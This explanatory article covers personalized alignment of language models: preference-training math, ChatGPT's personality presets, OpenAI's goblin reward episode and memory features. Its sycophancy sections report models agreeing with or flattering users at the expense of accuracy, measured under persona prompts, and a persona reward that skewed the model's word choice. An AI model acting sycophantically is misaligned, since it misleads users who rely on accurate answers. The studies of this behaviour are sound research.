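# Personalized alignment of language models: persona presets and per-user preference learning

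## Why one trained model does not suit everyone, and the ways to tailor it

Personalized alignment means fitting a language model's behaviour to each user. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece after another, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their makers usually train one model, give it one default manner and offer it to everybody. In April 2025, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to explain why it was withdrawing an over-flattering version of ChatGPT. The company said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".

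The ways to tailor a model range from a menu of preset personalities to separate training for each person. They address a problem that arises from how a model acquires its default behavior, which does not suit everyone.

### How preference training works

After its initial training on a large body of text, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes the usual solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers. Next they show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They use many thousands of these records, called preference pairs, to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Finally they generate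 many answers with the model being trained, called the policy, score each with the reward model, and adjust the policy's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask people to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Judges often rate their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but training normally uses only which answer they preferred. AI models now make some of these judgements too, and the balance of human and AI judgements used to train the newest models is not public.

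To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two answers to the same prompt, r(y) is the score of answer y, and P is the probability that a judge picks y₁. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 for y₁ gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

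The formula has no variable for the person choosing, so when two people disagree, the reward model cannot score a response differently for each of them.

### Sixty users who want short answers and forty who want long ones

Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones. Let d be the short answer's score minus the long one's. The average training loss is −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(d)), which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

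A lead of 0.41 accurately summarises the group, since there is a 60% chance that the short answer will please a randomly chosen user. The problem arises when a policy simply maximises the score, because it will then write the short answer every time, for all 100 users. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the general result, which it calls "preference collapse". Without constraints, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, however narrow the lead.

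Developers limit this effect by subtracting a penalty, weighted by a number β, that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worked out how much this helps. If a share p of people prefers an answer, the optimal policy writes it with probability proportional to p^(1/β) times its probability under the starting model. Suppose the starting model wrote short and long answers equally often. At β = 1, the policy would reproduce the 60/40 split in preferences. But developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the shares to between the 10th and 100th power. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the 10th power, about 58 to 1, and the policy writes short answers 98% of the time. With an 80/20 split, the figure is 99.9999%. These are optima of the training objective,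 and a real training run may stop short of them. The same result holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Slocum and his co-authors propose a change to the penalty that lets a developer restore the 60/40 mix in the output. That may well be the right aim for a model that answers questions about public policy, where readers ought to see more than one view, but it does little for individual users. If a model writes short answers 60% of the time, at random, the 60 users who prefer short answers get them 60% of the time, and the 40 who prefer long answers get them 40% of the time. On any one question, it satisfies 52 of the 100 users on average, while a model that always writes short answers satisfies 60. To satisfy more than 60, the system needs information about which user is asking.

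With more than two possible answers, the winner need not be the majority's favourite. *Differential Voting* (2026) restates the classical result that, for one fixed pair, this kind of training recovers the side that the majority takes. But across many answers, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an idealised reward model ranks them exactly as the Borda count does, an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores each option by its average success against all the others. Suppose the example also includes a medium-length answer, and 45 users rank short first, then medium, then long; 15 rank medium first, then short, then long; and 40 rank long first, then medium, then short. Short still beats long by 60 to 40, but medium beats short by 55 to 45 and long by 60 to 40, so medium gets the top score even though only 15 people rank it first.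 Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, has this situation in mind when she writes of training for an "average user" who may not exist.

### How much people really differ

This matters only if raters disagree because their preferences really differ. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree with one another 37% of the time in one widely used dataset of preference pairs, but that researchers attribute much of this to random error. When a rater dissents because of a lapse in attention, the majority vote should prevail.

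The best evidence for stable differences comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and prepared answers that leaned towards either secular or traditional values, and towards either self-expression or material security. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 prompts. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country each combination of these values had a substantial share of people who clearly favoured it. When the researchers gave the prompts to 21 language models, the English answers were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Because the researchers built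 the differences into the answers, the survey shows that people diverge when offered answers that reflect different values, but not how often ordinary questions call for such a choice.

The study also found an obstacle to learning preferences from comparisons. Developers usually get the competing answers by sampling a model several times, but only 15% of the sets of four answers sampled this way contained a traditional one. If users never see the answer they would have preferred, they cannot choose it, and their recorded choices will look like agreement. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

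One person's preferences also vary. Gârbacea notes that the same user may want one kind of answer when casually exploring a topic and another before an important decision, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, adds that preferences drift even during labelling. A system that records a user as preferring short answers will therefore sometimes be wrong about what that user wants.

### Six ways to tailor a model

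The methods below run from the shallowest intervention in the machinery to the deepest.

1. Picking a preset. The service stores one choice from a menu of personalities. A developer can produce the effect with a system prompt, meaning hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's message (the RLHF Book reproduces one that asks for every answer in the style of a pirate), and the weights stay as they are.
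2. Writing instructions. The service stores the user's own account of who they are and how they want to be answered, which is how OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature. The model reads this text along with each new conversation, and according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* an edit affects only future ones.
3. Memory. The service stores facts about the user or past chats, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds files and connected apps such as Gmail to the possible sources. Selected items go into the prompt: an example in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is a plain list of memories, with an instruction to use the relevant ones and not force in the rest.
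4. In-context examples. The system stores earlier conversations or preference pairs from the user and places some of them before the new question, the approach that Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?*, examine. The model has to work out the pattern for itself, again with no change to its weights.
5. A per-user reward. The system stores a compact estimate of the user's tastes, often a handful of numbers, and the reward model's score now depends on who is asking. Developers can use that score to train the policy, to pick the best of several finished answers, or to steer the choice of each next word as the policy writes.
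6. Per-user weights. The system stores an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on one person's data and added to the shared model. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, put the size of such modules at under 1% of the model's parameters, but Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models*, warn that keeping a separate one for each member of a large user base is expensive in both storage and computation.

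Commercial products mostly use methods near the top of the list. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all quickly adopted persistent memory. Gârbacea thinks the more lightweight methods are limited, because a prompt can guide a model's surface behaviour but can't easily change its underlying reasoning, whereas training can.

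Personalization methods that alter the model itself do not necessarily change its answers more substantially than a prompt does. A user who writes "I am a nurse, skip the basics and give me the dosages" changes what the answer contains with one line. An adapter trained for hours on someone's chats might learn only a preference for short paragraphs.

### Two worries and three tests

One worry is that personalization only lets users choose a style. The RLHF Book describes preference training as largely about style, together with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A forum essay, *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, discusses the stronger view that such training selects one of the characters the model already learned in its initial training. If so, personalization could amount to letting each user choose from the same set of characters. Lambert, who wrote the book, rejects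 the idea that later training is merely superficial, and cites models that became better at reasoning through it. But his examples involve training on mathematics problems, where a computer can check the answer, so they don't show what training on one person's likes and dislikes can do.

The other worry is that tailoring anything deeper than style works only while the user keeps supplying the judgement. Guan and colleagues observe that people seldom state their preferences, because they are reluctant to, cannot put them into words, or are unaware of them. Preferences are also hard to infer. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that one person's interactions are often too few for a system to learn anything useful. A tailored assistant might then perform well only when its user explains, corrects and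 chooses at every turn, which would make it unclear how much the tailoring had contributed.

Products, training methods and experiments are hard to compare directly because they store different things and are scored differently, but we can ask three questions about all of them.

Tailoring can change the substance of an answer or only its manner. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One reply draws on the person's faith and another offers secular comfort, so the consolation itself differs. Giving the same advice in fewer words, or with more warmth, would change only the manner. Facts such as the boiling point of water should not change with a user's tastes, and most proposals set some limits on what may vary.

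A proper test of personalization hides some of a user's choices from the system and checks whether it can predict them. Giving concise answers to someone who asked for them requires no prediction. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) split each user's preference pairs in two, infer the user's tastes from one part and check the predictions against the other. This is a demanding standard. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark built to separate personal fit from general quality, the best reward model tested reached 75.94%, so it misjudged about one case in four.

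Evidence about an individual user runs out early, and a system then has to rely on something else. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per person in PRISM, a dataset that researchers often use for this work. If a newcomer with no history joins the 100 users in the earlier example, a system that falls back on the shared reward model will write a short answer, because 60 of those users preferred it. A system that borrows from users who seem similar, as Lee and colleagues' method does once it has a few choices to go on, still relies on the preferences of strangers, though fewer of them. The system could also ask the newcomer, who may not yet know what they prefer.

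## ChatGPT's personality presets

OpenAI has published part of the hidden text behind one of ChatGPT's personality presets, and an account of how training for that preset changed the model for people who had never selected it. This makes the presets worth examining closely, even though picking one may be the shallowest way to tailor a model.

### From four personalities to seven styles

OpenAI introduced the presets with GPT-5 in August 2025, offering four personalities besides the default: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. GPT-5 replaced the older GPT-4o, and some paying subscribers told OpenAI that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, kept it until February 2026, and said the complaints had shaped the personality and customization options of the next two models.

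The first of these, GPT-5.1, arrived in November 2025 with eight options. OpenAI renamed the original four and added Professional, Candid and Quirky. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that on 19 December the company added separate controls for four traits: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Each can be set to More, Default or Less.

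In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, which left seven base styles. In October the radio host Kim Komando listed the same seven styles and four traits in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (2026).

| Base style | OpenAI's description, shortened | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Clear and neutral | August 2025 |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty, reflects the user's thoughts back | August 2025, as Listener |
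| Efficient | Concise and plain | August 2025, as Robot |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry, but practical | August 2025, as Cynic |
| Professional | Polished, precise and formal | November 2025 |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging, with clear next steps | November 2025 |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | November 2025 |
| Nerdy | Playful and enthusiastic about knowledge | August 2025, as Nerd; withdrawn March 2026 |

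OpenAI also revises the default personality, which changes how ChatGPT responds to users who have never opened the personality menu. The 22 January 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, titled "Personality System Prompt Update", announces a default that is more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context.

### What happens when a user picks one

A preset adds instructions to the system prompt, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reproduces part of the text for Nerdy. The excerpt begins "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" and then instructs the model to be enthusiastic about science and critical thinking, undercut pretension with playful language, and discuss weighty subjects without self-seriousness. The instructions describe how the model should talk and include nothing about the particular person who chose the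 preset.

ChatGPT's personality presets depend on both prompt instructions and training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train the model to follow such instructions, with a reward signal that scores how well an answer fits the personality. The training for at least one preset on the menu has therefore changed the model's weights.

Custom instructions and memories go into the same prompt as the preset and can weaken its effect. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious, professional replies, may override the chosen personality or make it less noticeable, and that instructions during a conversation can do the same. Komando advises anyone who wants blunter answers to delete phrases like "be encouraging" from their custom instructions and to ask ChatGPT what it remembers about how they like it to talk.

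Models do not settle such conflicts reliably. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open-weight models on 200 conversations whose system prompt contained a rule that a program could check, such as a three-sentence limit or a ban on formatting. The answers obeyed the rule 86% of the time without any added style, but only 58% of the time when a style description followed the rule. Putting the rule last and stating explicitly that it took priority raised compliance only to 66%. ChatGPT runs on stronger models, which may do better, but the experiment shows why a preset and a custom instruction can each weaken the other.

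If a user asks for code, an email, a social media post or a résumé, ChatGPT should follow the request and its context and leave the personality out. This makes sense because the user who chose the personality is not the intended reader. An employer reads the résumé, for example, and a computer runs the code. The personality can still affect how ChatGPT introduces the result. In OpenAI's sample replies to a request for a simple maze game, Cynical opens with a joke about Pac-Man, Quirky opens with an emoji, and Efficient gives no introduction.

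### Why the menu is short

When GPT-5.1 came out, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, explained the thinking behind the menu in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. She wrote that ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and that the company's research found they differed widely, with some wanting direct, neutral answers and others wanting empathy and conversation. She conceded that eight personalities do not cover human diversity, but said many people prefer "simple, guided control" to many settings or an empty text box. For those who want finer control, OpenAI improved custom instructions at the same time, so that a rule such as "no em dashes" would hold for a whole conversation.

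Simo reported that most people want both directness and empathy at different times, but from one assistant rather than several personas. They want it to be gentler about health or relationships and brisker when they are searching for something. A preset uses the same manner for every topic, so for these people the default personality has to adapt, which was the aim of OpenAI's January update.

The current menu allows more combinations than its length suggests. With seven base styles and four traits of three settings each, there are

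7 × 3⁴ = 7 × 81 = 567

ways to set it. If 800 million people spread themselves evenly across them, about 1.4 million would share each one.

Nearly all of this variety is in the manner of the answers. The four traits, which account for the factor of 81, control tone, layout and emoji. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* specifies that reducing warmth or enthusiasm should not change an answer's length or completeness. Any difference in substance has to come from the base style, and a few of the base style descriptions do mention content. Candid is supposed to point out risks and gaps, and Friendly is supposed to bring up trade-offs and likely outcomes. Even if every base style differed in substance, users could choose among only seven kinds of substance, each with 81 variations in manner.

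No setting lets a grieving user ask for consolation that draws on their faith. The 60 users from the earlier example who prefer short answers can pick Efficient, but the 40 who prefer long ones have no matching preset and must write a custom instruction. Komando notes that the settings make ChatGPT blunter but not more accurate.

The style of a reply isn't entirely separate from its substance, although the preset menu implies that it is. OpenAI shows sample replies to a request for quick advice before a big presentation. The Efficient reply recommends choosing one core message and repeating it, the Professional reply gives a breathing exercise with counts in seconds, and the Candid reply suggests thinking about helping the audience instead of impressing it. But ChatGPT might also have given three different pieces of advice if asked three times in the same style, so the samples alone don't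 show how much the preset contributed.

### The goblins

Training for one preset made ChatGPT mention goblins and gremlins more often, a side effect that OpenAI took months to trace. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this alarming at the time.

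GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in March 2026, and this time the analysis pointed to the Nerdy preset, which produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI reasoned that if the word had merely been fashionable on the internet, it would have spread more evenly.

The system prompt tells the model to be playful but never mentions goblins, so OpenAI examined the training. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that the model had produced to the same task during reinforcement learning. They checked how each reward signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers without either word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.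 OpenAI had wanted playful metaphors and had unknowingly given higher rewards to metaphors about creatures.

That explained the mentions of goblins under the preset, but a third of the mentions came from outside it. So OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This fits both facts, because if both rates double, goblins appear twice as often as before without the prompt but are still far more common with it.

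The way reinforcement learning changes a model makes such a spread possible. In simplified form, each training step changes the weights θ by an amount proportional to

r(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x, c)

where x is the user's message, c is the system prompt, y is the answer, r(y) is its reward and π_θ(y | x, c) is the probability that the policy writes that answer. The gradient symbol ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to make the answer more likely. The Nerdy reward entered this formula only when c contained the Nerdy instructions. But the model has one set of weights, and it uses the same θ to answer people with any other system prompt. Nothing in the step itself confines the change to one value of c.

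The tic also spread through the training data, in what OpenAI describes as a loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, which then became more common in the model's answers during training. OpenAI reused some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and this strengthened the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found the same habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

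OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in mid-March, after which goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data for creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy preset, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI added a line to the system prompt telling GPT-5.5 to avoid them, and published a command for programmers who wanted the creature references back. OpenAI had given Nerdy's users a more general explanation when it withdrew the preset. In the release note, which devicebase reproduces, it wrote that it was doing so "to simplify options and improve response quality" and would move them to the default style.

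OpenAI's evidence for the spread is good but circumstantial. The company observed two rates rising together, but it does not report training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward to check whether goblin mentions still increased. GPT-5.5 had the habit without the preset, which is consistent with the explanation. However, its fine-tuning data contained the words, so this supports the second route more than the first.

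Rewarding a model for following a preset's instructions changes weights that all users share, so it can affect the model's behavior outside that preset. Withdrawing the preset later doesn't reverse those changes, whereas a preset that consists only of instructions has no effect once the user switches it off. OpenAI was also lucky that the symptom was a rare word, "goblin", which a simple search can count. If a reward for a friendly preset had made the model slightly more willing to agree with mistaken users, that tendency could have spread by the same two routes, and a keyword search would not have found it.

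### Does a persona make a model more sycophantic?

Several presets instruct ChatGPT to be warm or encouraging, so an obvious check is whether they make it too agreeable. OpenAI had already withdrawn one over-flattering model in April 2025. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether short persona prompts change a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. They tested seven conditions: a control, a sceptic who thinks critically, and one persona for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They did 1,800 runs across five tasks and two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they consider strongly aligned, and Amazon's Nova Lite, which they consider lightly aligned.

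Claude gave sycophantic answers about 15% of the time whatever the persona. Nova Lite began at 30% in the control condition. An instruction to be enthusiastic, the persona for extraversion, took it to 50%, and openness took it to 45%. The sceptic brought it down to 5%. A revised version of *The Alignment Floor* (2026) summarises each model with a single number, the range of its sycophancy rates across personas:

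Δ_floor(m) = max_p S(m, p) − min_p S(m, p)

Here S(m, p) is the rate for model m under persona p. The result is 5 percentage points for Claude and 45 for Nova Lite, where lower is better despite the metric's name.

Agreeableness raised Nova Lite's rate by less than any of the other four traits. This is surprising because *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), another study of role-playing models, starts from the hypothesis that agreeable personas are the sycophantic ones. *The Alignment Floor* proposes that the direction of the instructions explains the results. The sceptic is told to resist the user's claims, while every other persona is told in some way to engage with them.

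The ordering of the personas is uncertain because each rate comes from only 20 runs. The rates of 30% and 50% represent six and ten sycophantic answers. If enthusiasm had no effect, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in six. The difference between one sycophantic answer for the sceptic and ten for enthusiasm would be much less likely to occur by chance. Claude's highest and lowest rates differ by one answer in 20.

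Comparing two models also cannot show that alignment made the difference. Nova Lite is a small, cheap model, and Claude Sonnet differs from it in size, maker and much else besides safety training. The revised version is more careful about this than the first, and presents the result as an existence proof that at least one model hardly moves and at least one moves a great deal.

The study did not test ChatGPT, so it does not show what ChatGPT's enthusiasm setting does. Developers can still use its procedure of measuring the range on a small panel of personas before offering any of them to users. Zhang, Wang and their co-authors also suggest placing a sceptical persona underneath the one the user picks, so that an enthusiastic assistant could still question mistaken claims.

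### Whether an effect survives a change of model

A developer who has measured a persona's effects on one model would like the result to hold for the next. *The Alignment Floor* reports a correlation of just 0.006 between persona effects in its two models, but Claude's sycophancy rates barely changed, so there was little variation to correlate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, used much more data to examine whether persona effects carry over between models. Their personas are simulated survey respondents, such as someone with a high tolerance for risk, rather than assistant styles, but both kinds work through a line in the prompt that changes what the model writes.

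The researchers gave a model a question with two possible answers, A and B, and recorded its log odds, log p(A) − log p(B). Then they changed one attribute of the persona and recorded the log odds again. The difference is the effect of that attribute. A change that raised the probability of A from 50% to 73% would have an effect of about 1. They measured the effects of 57 attributes, from age to religious values, in seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and the same model after further training.

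Zhou and his co-authors next looked for a rule connecting the effects before and after that training. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by one number, g. A richer rule has a separate multiplier for every attribute in each of three types of task, 171 in total. They fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. The richer rule did better by 3.1 points in OLMo-3 and 1.3 in Qwen2.5, where one point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects. In the other five model pairs, its advantage did not pass their strictest test. So in at least some models, persona effects follow a pattern that holds for new questions.

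The pattern did not transfer from one pair to another, and the paper calls it "predictable without being portable". The team applied the multipliers from each pair to every other pair, adjusting for overall strength. In 40 of the 42 transfers, the borrowed multipliers predicted worse than a single parameter fitted to the new model, and in 29 the loss was statistically significant. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but left a median gain of only 0.03 points. Rewording the prompt also made the multipliers less accurate. In all six pairs tested this way, multipliers refitted to the new wording predicted better than the old ones.

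ChatGPT's personality menu changes far less often than the models behind it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after launching it with the new presets, and introduced GPT-6 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mention no change to the menu in the weeks around GPT-6's introduction. A person who picked Friendly in November 2025 has kept the label through several models, but Zhou's results give no reason to assume that it has the same effect in each. Those results come from small models and forced choices between two answers, so they give OpenAI a reason to test the presets again but don't prove that their effects have changed.

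When the researchers put a single trait statement into a long, detailed profile, its effect shrank to between 2% and 10% of what it had been alone. They tested base models, which aren't trained as assistants, but the result suggests that a one-line style might also fade in a prompt full of facts stored in memory. The researchers also compared models' simulated answers with real American surveys. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas matched the human answers less well. Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers corrected how confident the simulated answers were. Even so, a strong reaction to a persona doesn't show that the persona fits anyone.

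### A recognisable style that suits the user no better

Doan and colleagues tested fit more directly in November 2026. Most of their project concerns synthetic users, simulated people whose messages train other models. They built a bank of 743,010 user profiles, each with a background and a way of typing, and used it to rewrite the user's side of about 1.24 million conversations. As a pilot, they also gave the assistant a personality. They wrote 12 response styles that closely resemble ChatGPT's presets, including a knowledgeable friend with light humour, compact expert prose without preamble, and a gentle tone for stressful subjects.

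A language model matched a style to each user using their first message, typing habits, attitude to AI and ease with technology. It was not given their age, gender, occupation or country. For 1,000 conversations, the researchers kept the user's messages fixed and generated the assistant's replies in four ways: with no extra instructions, with a description of the user, with the matched style, and with both. Another model judged the results.

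| What the assistant model was given | Replies recognisably in the matched style | Same content as the default reply | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 19.4% | – | 521 |
| Description of the user | 25.4% | 36.9% | 266 |
| Matched style | 71.1% | 40.0% | 313 |
| Both | 66.8% | 35.9% | 271 |

The judge recognised the intended style in 71.1% of replies written with instructions to use it, compared with 19.4% of replies written without them. Replies met users' explicit format and length requests about equally often in all four versions.

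The judge then compared replies in pairs and picked the one that suited the user better. Replies generated with both the user description and the style beat the default replies 61 to 39 and those generated with the style alone 58 to 41. They tied with replies generated with the description alone, 49 to 51. The description improved the fit, and adding the style to it only changed how the assistant sounded.

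The choice of style still matters. In an earlier round with 604 conversations, the matched style beat a randomly chosen one by 60.0 to 39.9. A poorly chosen style therefore makes responses worse, while a well-chosen one only matches the results of giving the model a description of the user and no preset style.

The pilot also helps show whether a preset changes the content of replies as well as their manner, which OpenAI's sample replies left unclear. The judge found that two default replies generated independently for the same message had the same content 59.6% of the time. When one reply used a matched style, agreement with the default fell to 40.0%. The style instruction therefore changed content more than chance variation would, perhaps partly because the styled replies were about 200 words shorter. In the 604-conversation round, the researchers tried writing the reply first and restyling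 it afterwards, and 96.9% of replies kept their content. A company that wants a preset to affect only manner could do the same, but it would have to generate each answer twice.

The users in these comparisons were synthetic, and the judge was a single model that saw only a short card describing each user. When Doan and colleagues trained two small models on such conversations, the judge preferred replies from the models whose training data reflected the user's description, with win rates of 57.0% in one case and 66.3% in the other. The estimated rates for replies of equal length were only 48.8% and 52.1%, so much of the apparent fit may have been a preference for shorter replies. Adding a matched style to the description in this second experiment gave win rates of 48.1% and 42.0%, a near tie and a loss. People choosing for themselves in ChatGPT's settings might also do better than a model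 choosing for a fictional user, which the pilot could not test.

### What presets have going for them

Presets require few resources because the provider writes one set of instructions for each style, shared by everyone who picks it, and stores only a handful of choices per user. They need no preference pairs or separate reward model, and new users get the full effect from the first message.

Users can also see what they have chosen. Each setting has a name and a description, so someone who finds ChatGPT too sarcastic can look up the reason. This is harder when the tone depends on facts the system has gathered in the background. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* describes a weekend of testing the four traits, in which each change altered the replies at once. A new base style applies to every chat, including old ones, and switching back to Default restores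 the former manner just as quickly. OpenAI states that no personality alters ChatGPT's abilities or its safety rules.

Because OpenAI writes the presets, it can also decide which styles to leave out. Simo worried about personalization that only tells people what they want to hear, and compared it to editing her husband's traits so that he always agreed with her. None of the seven styles offers constant agreement, and Candid is presented as doing the opposite. Users can still ask for constant agreement, but they have to write the custom instruction themselves.

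Finally, OpenAI could test a short menu in full. Twenty runs for each of the 567 combinations would total 11,340 runs, about six times as many as *The Alignment Floor* used, and OpenAI could repeat them for every new model. Nobody could test all the instructions that hundreds of millions of people might write on their own.

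## Assistants that infer the user from past conversations

A preset works the same way for everyone who picks it, whereas memory draws on what one person has told the assistant. Memory can therefore tailor answers for someone who has never opened the settings, and it can change what an answer recommends as well as how it sounds. A model can use a person's history to infer what that person likes, or to infer what sort of person they are and assume they like what such people usually like.

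### How ChatGPT turns old chats into a tailored answer

ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, was a list of notes. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (June 2026), ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that picks out useful details from past chats without the user asking. The June 2026 version builds on that process, and OpenAI cut the compute this version needs about fivefold so that it could offer it to free users too.

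Suppose a user has asked ChatGPT over several months about wildlife photography, quiet restaurants and hotels with strong air conditioning, and now wants a plan for a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT uses the old chats to answer the new request in four steps.

1. Saving. The old chats stay in the user's history, alongside any notes the user asked ChatGPT to keep.
2. Condensing. The background process turns them into a summary of the user and revises it as time passes. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".
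3. Selecting. ChatGPT does not search the history for every response. According to OpenAI, it looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer.
4. Answering. The model reads the selected text together with the new question and writes a reply.

OpenAI's sample replies from ChatGPT with and without memory differ in ways that no preset could produce. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the Merlion statue, Chinatown and perhaps the beach. With memory, it suggests a bird park and a night safari, recommends restaurants that take reservations over crowded food halls, and warns the user to check the hotel's air conditioning.

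Users can see only part of the information ChatGPT uses to personalize its replies. The memory summary may leave out details, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT mention a fact less often but does not delete it. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any other source that contains it.

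OpenAI has also changed how temporary chats use memory. Originally, they did not use it at all, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Since late August 2026, the user chooses between Personalized and Unpersonalized before the first message and cannot switch afterwards. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reports that Unpersonalized is the default. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, neither kind adds to memory while it stays temporary. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one that memory may draw on, even if it began unpersonalized. For safety reasons, OpenAI can store a temporary chat for as long as 30 days, and in rare, high-risk situations ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations whatever the setting.

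With the new menu, users can ask the same question in both kinds of temporary chat and compare the answers, although two replies to one question often differ in content anyway.

### How Claude and Gemini do it

Anthropic replaced Claude's memory system in August 2026. The older system summarised a user's chats every 24 hours and supplied the summary to each new conversation outside a project. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now writes short topic files during the conversation, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. Paying subscribers can also ask Claude to search their old chats, and the search appears as a visible step in the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes this search as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages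 and adds them to the prompt.

By default, Claude does not store information about a user's health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. This keeps some group labels that could feed stereotypes out of memory. It also excludes facts specific to the person, such as a gluten allergy, so Anthropic lets users turn the restriction off.

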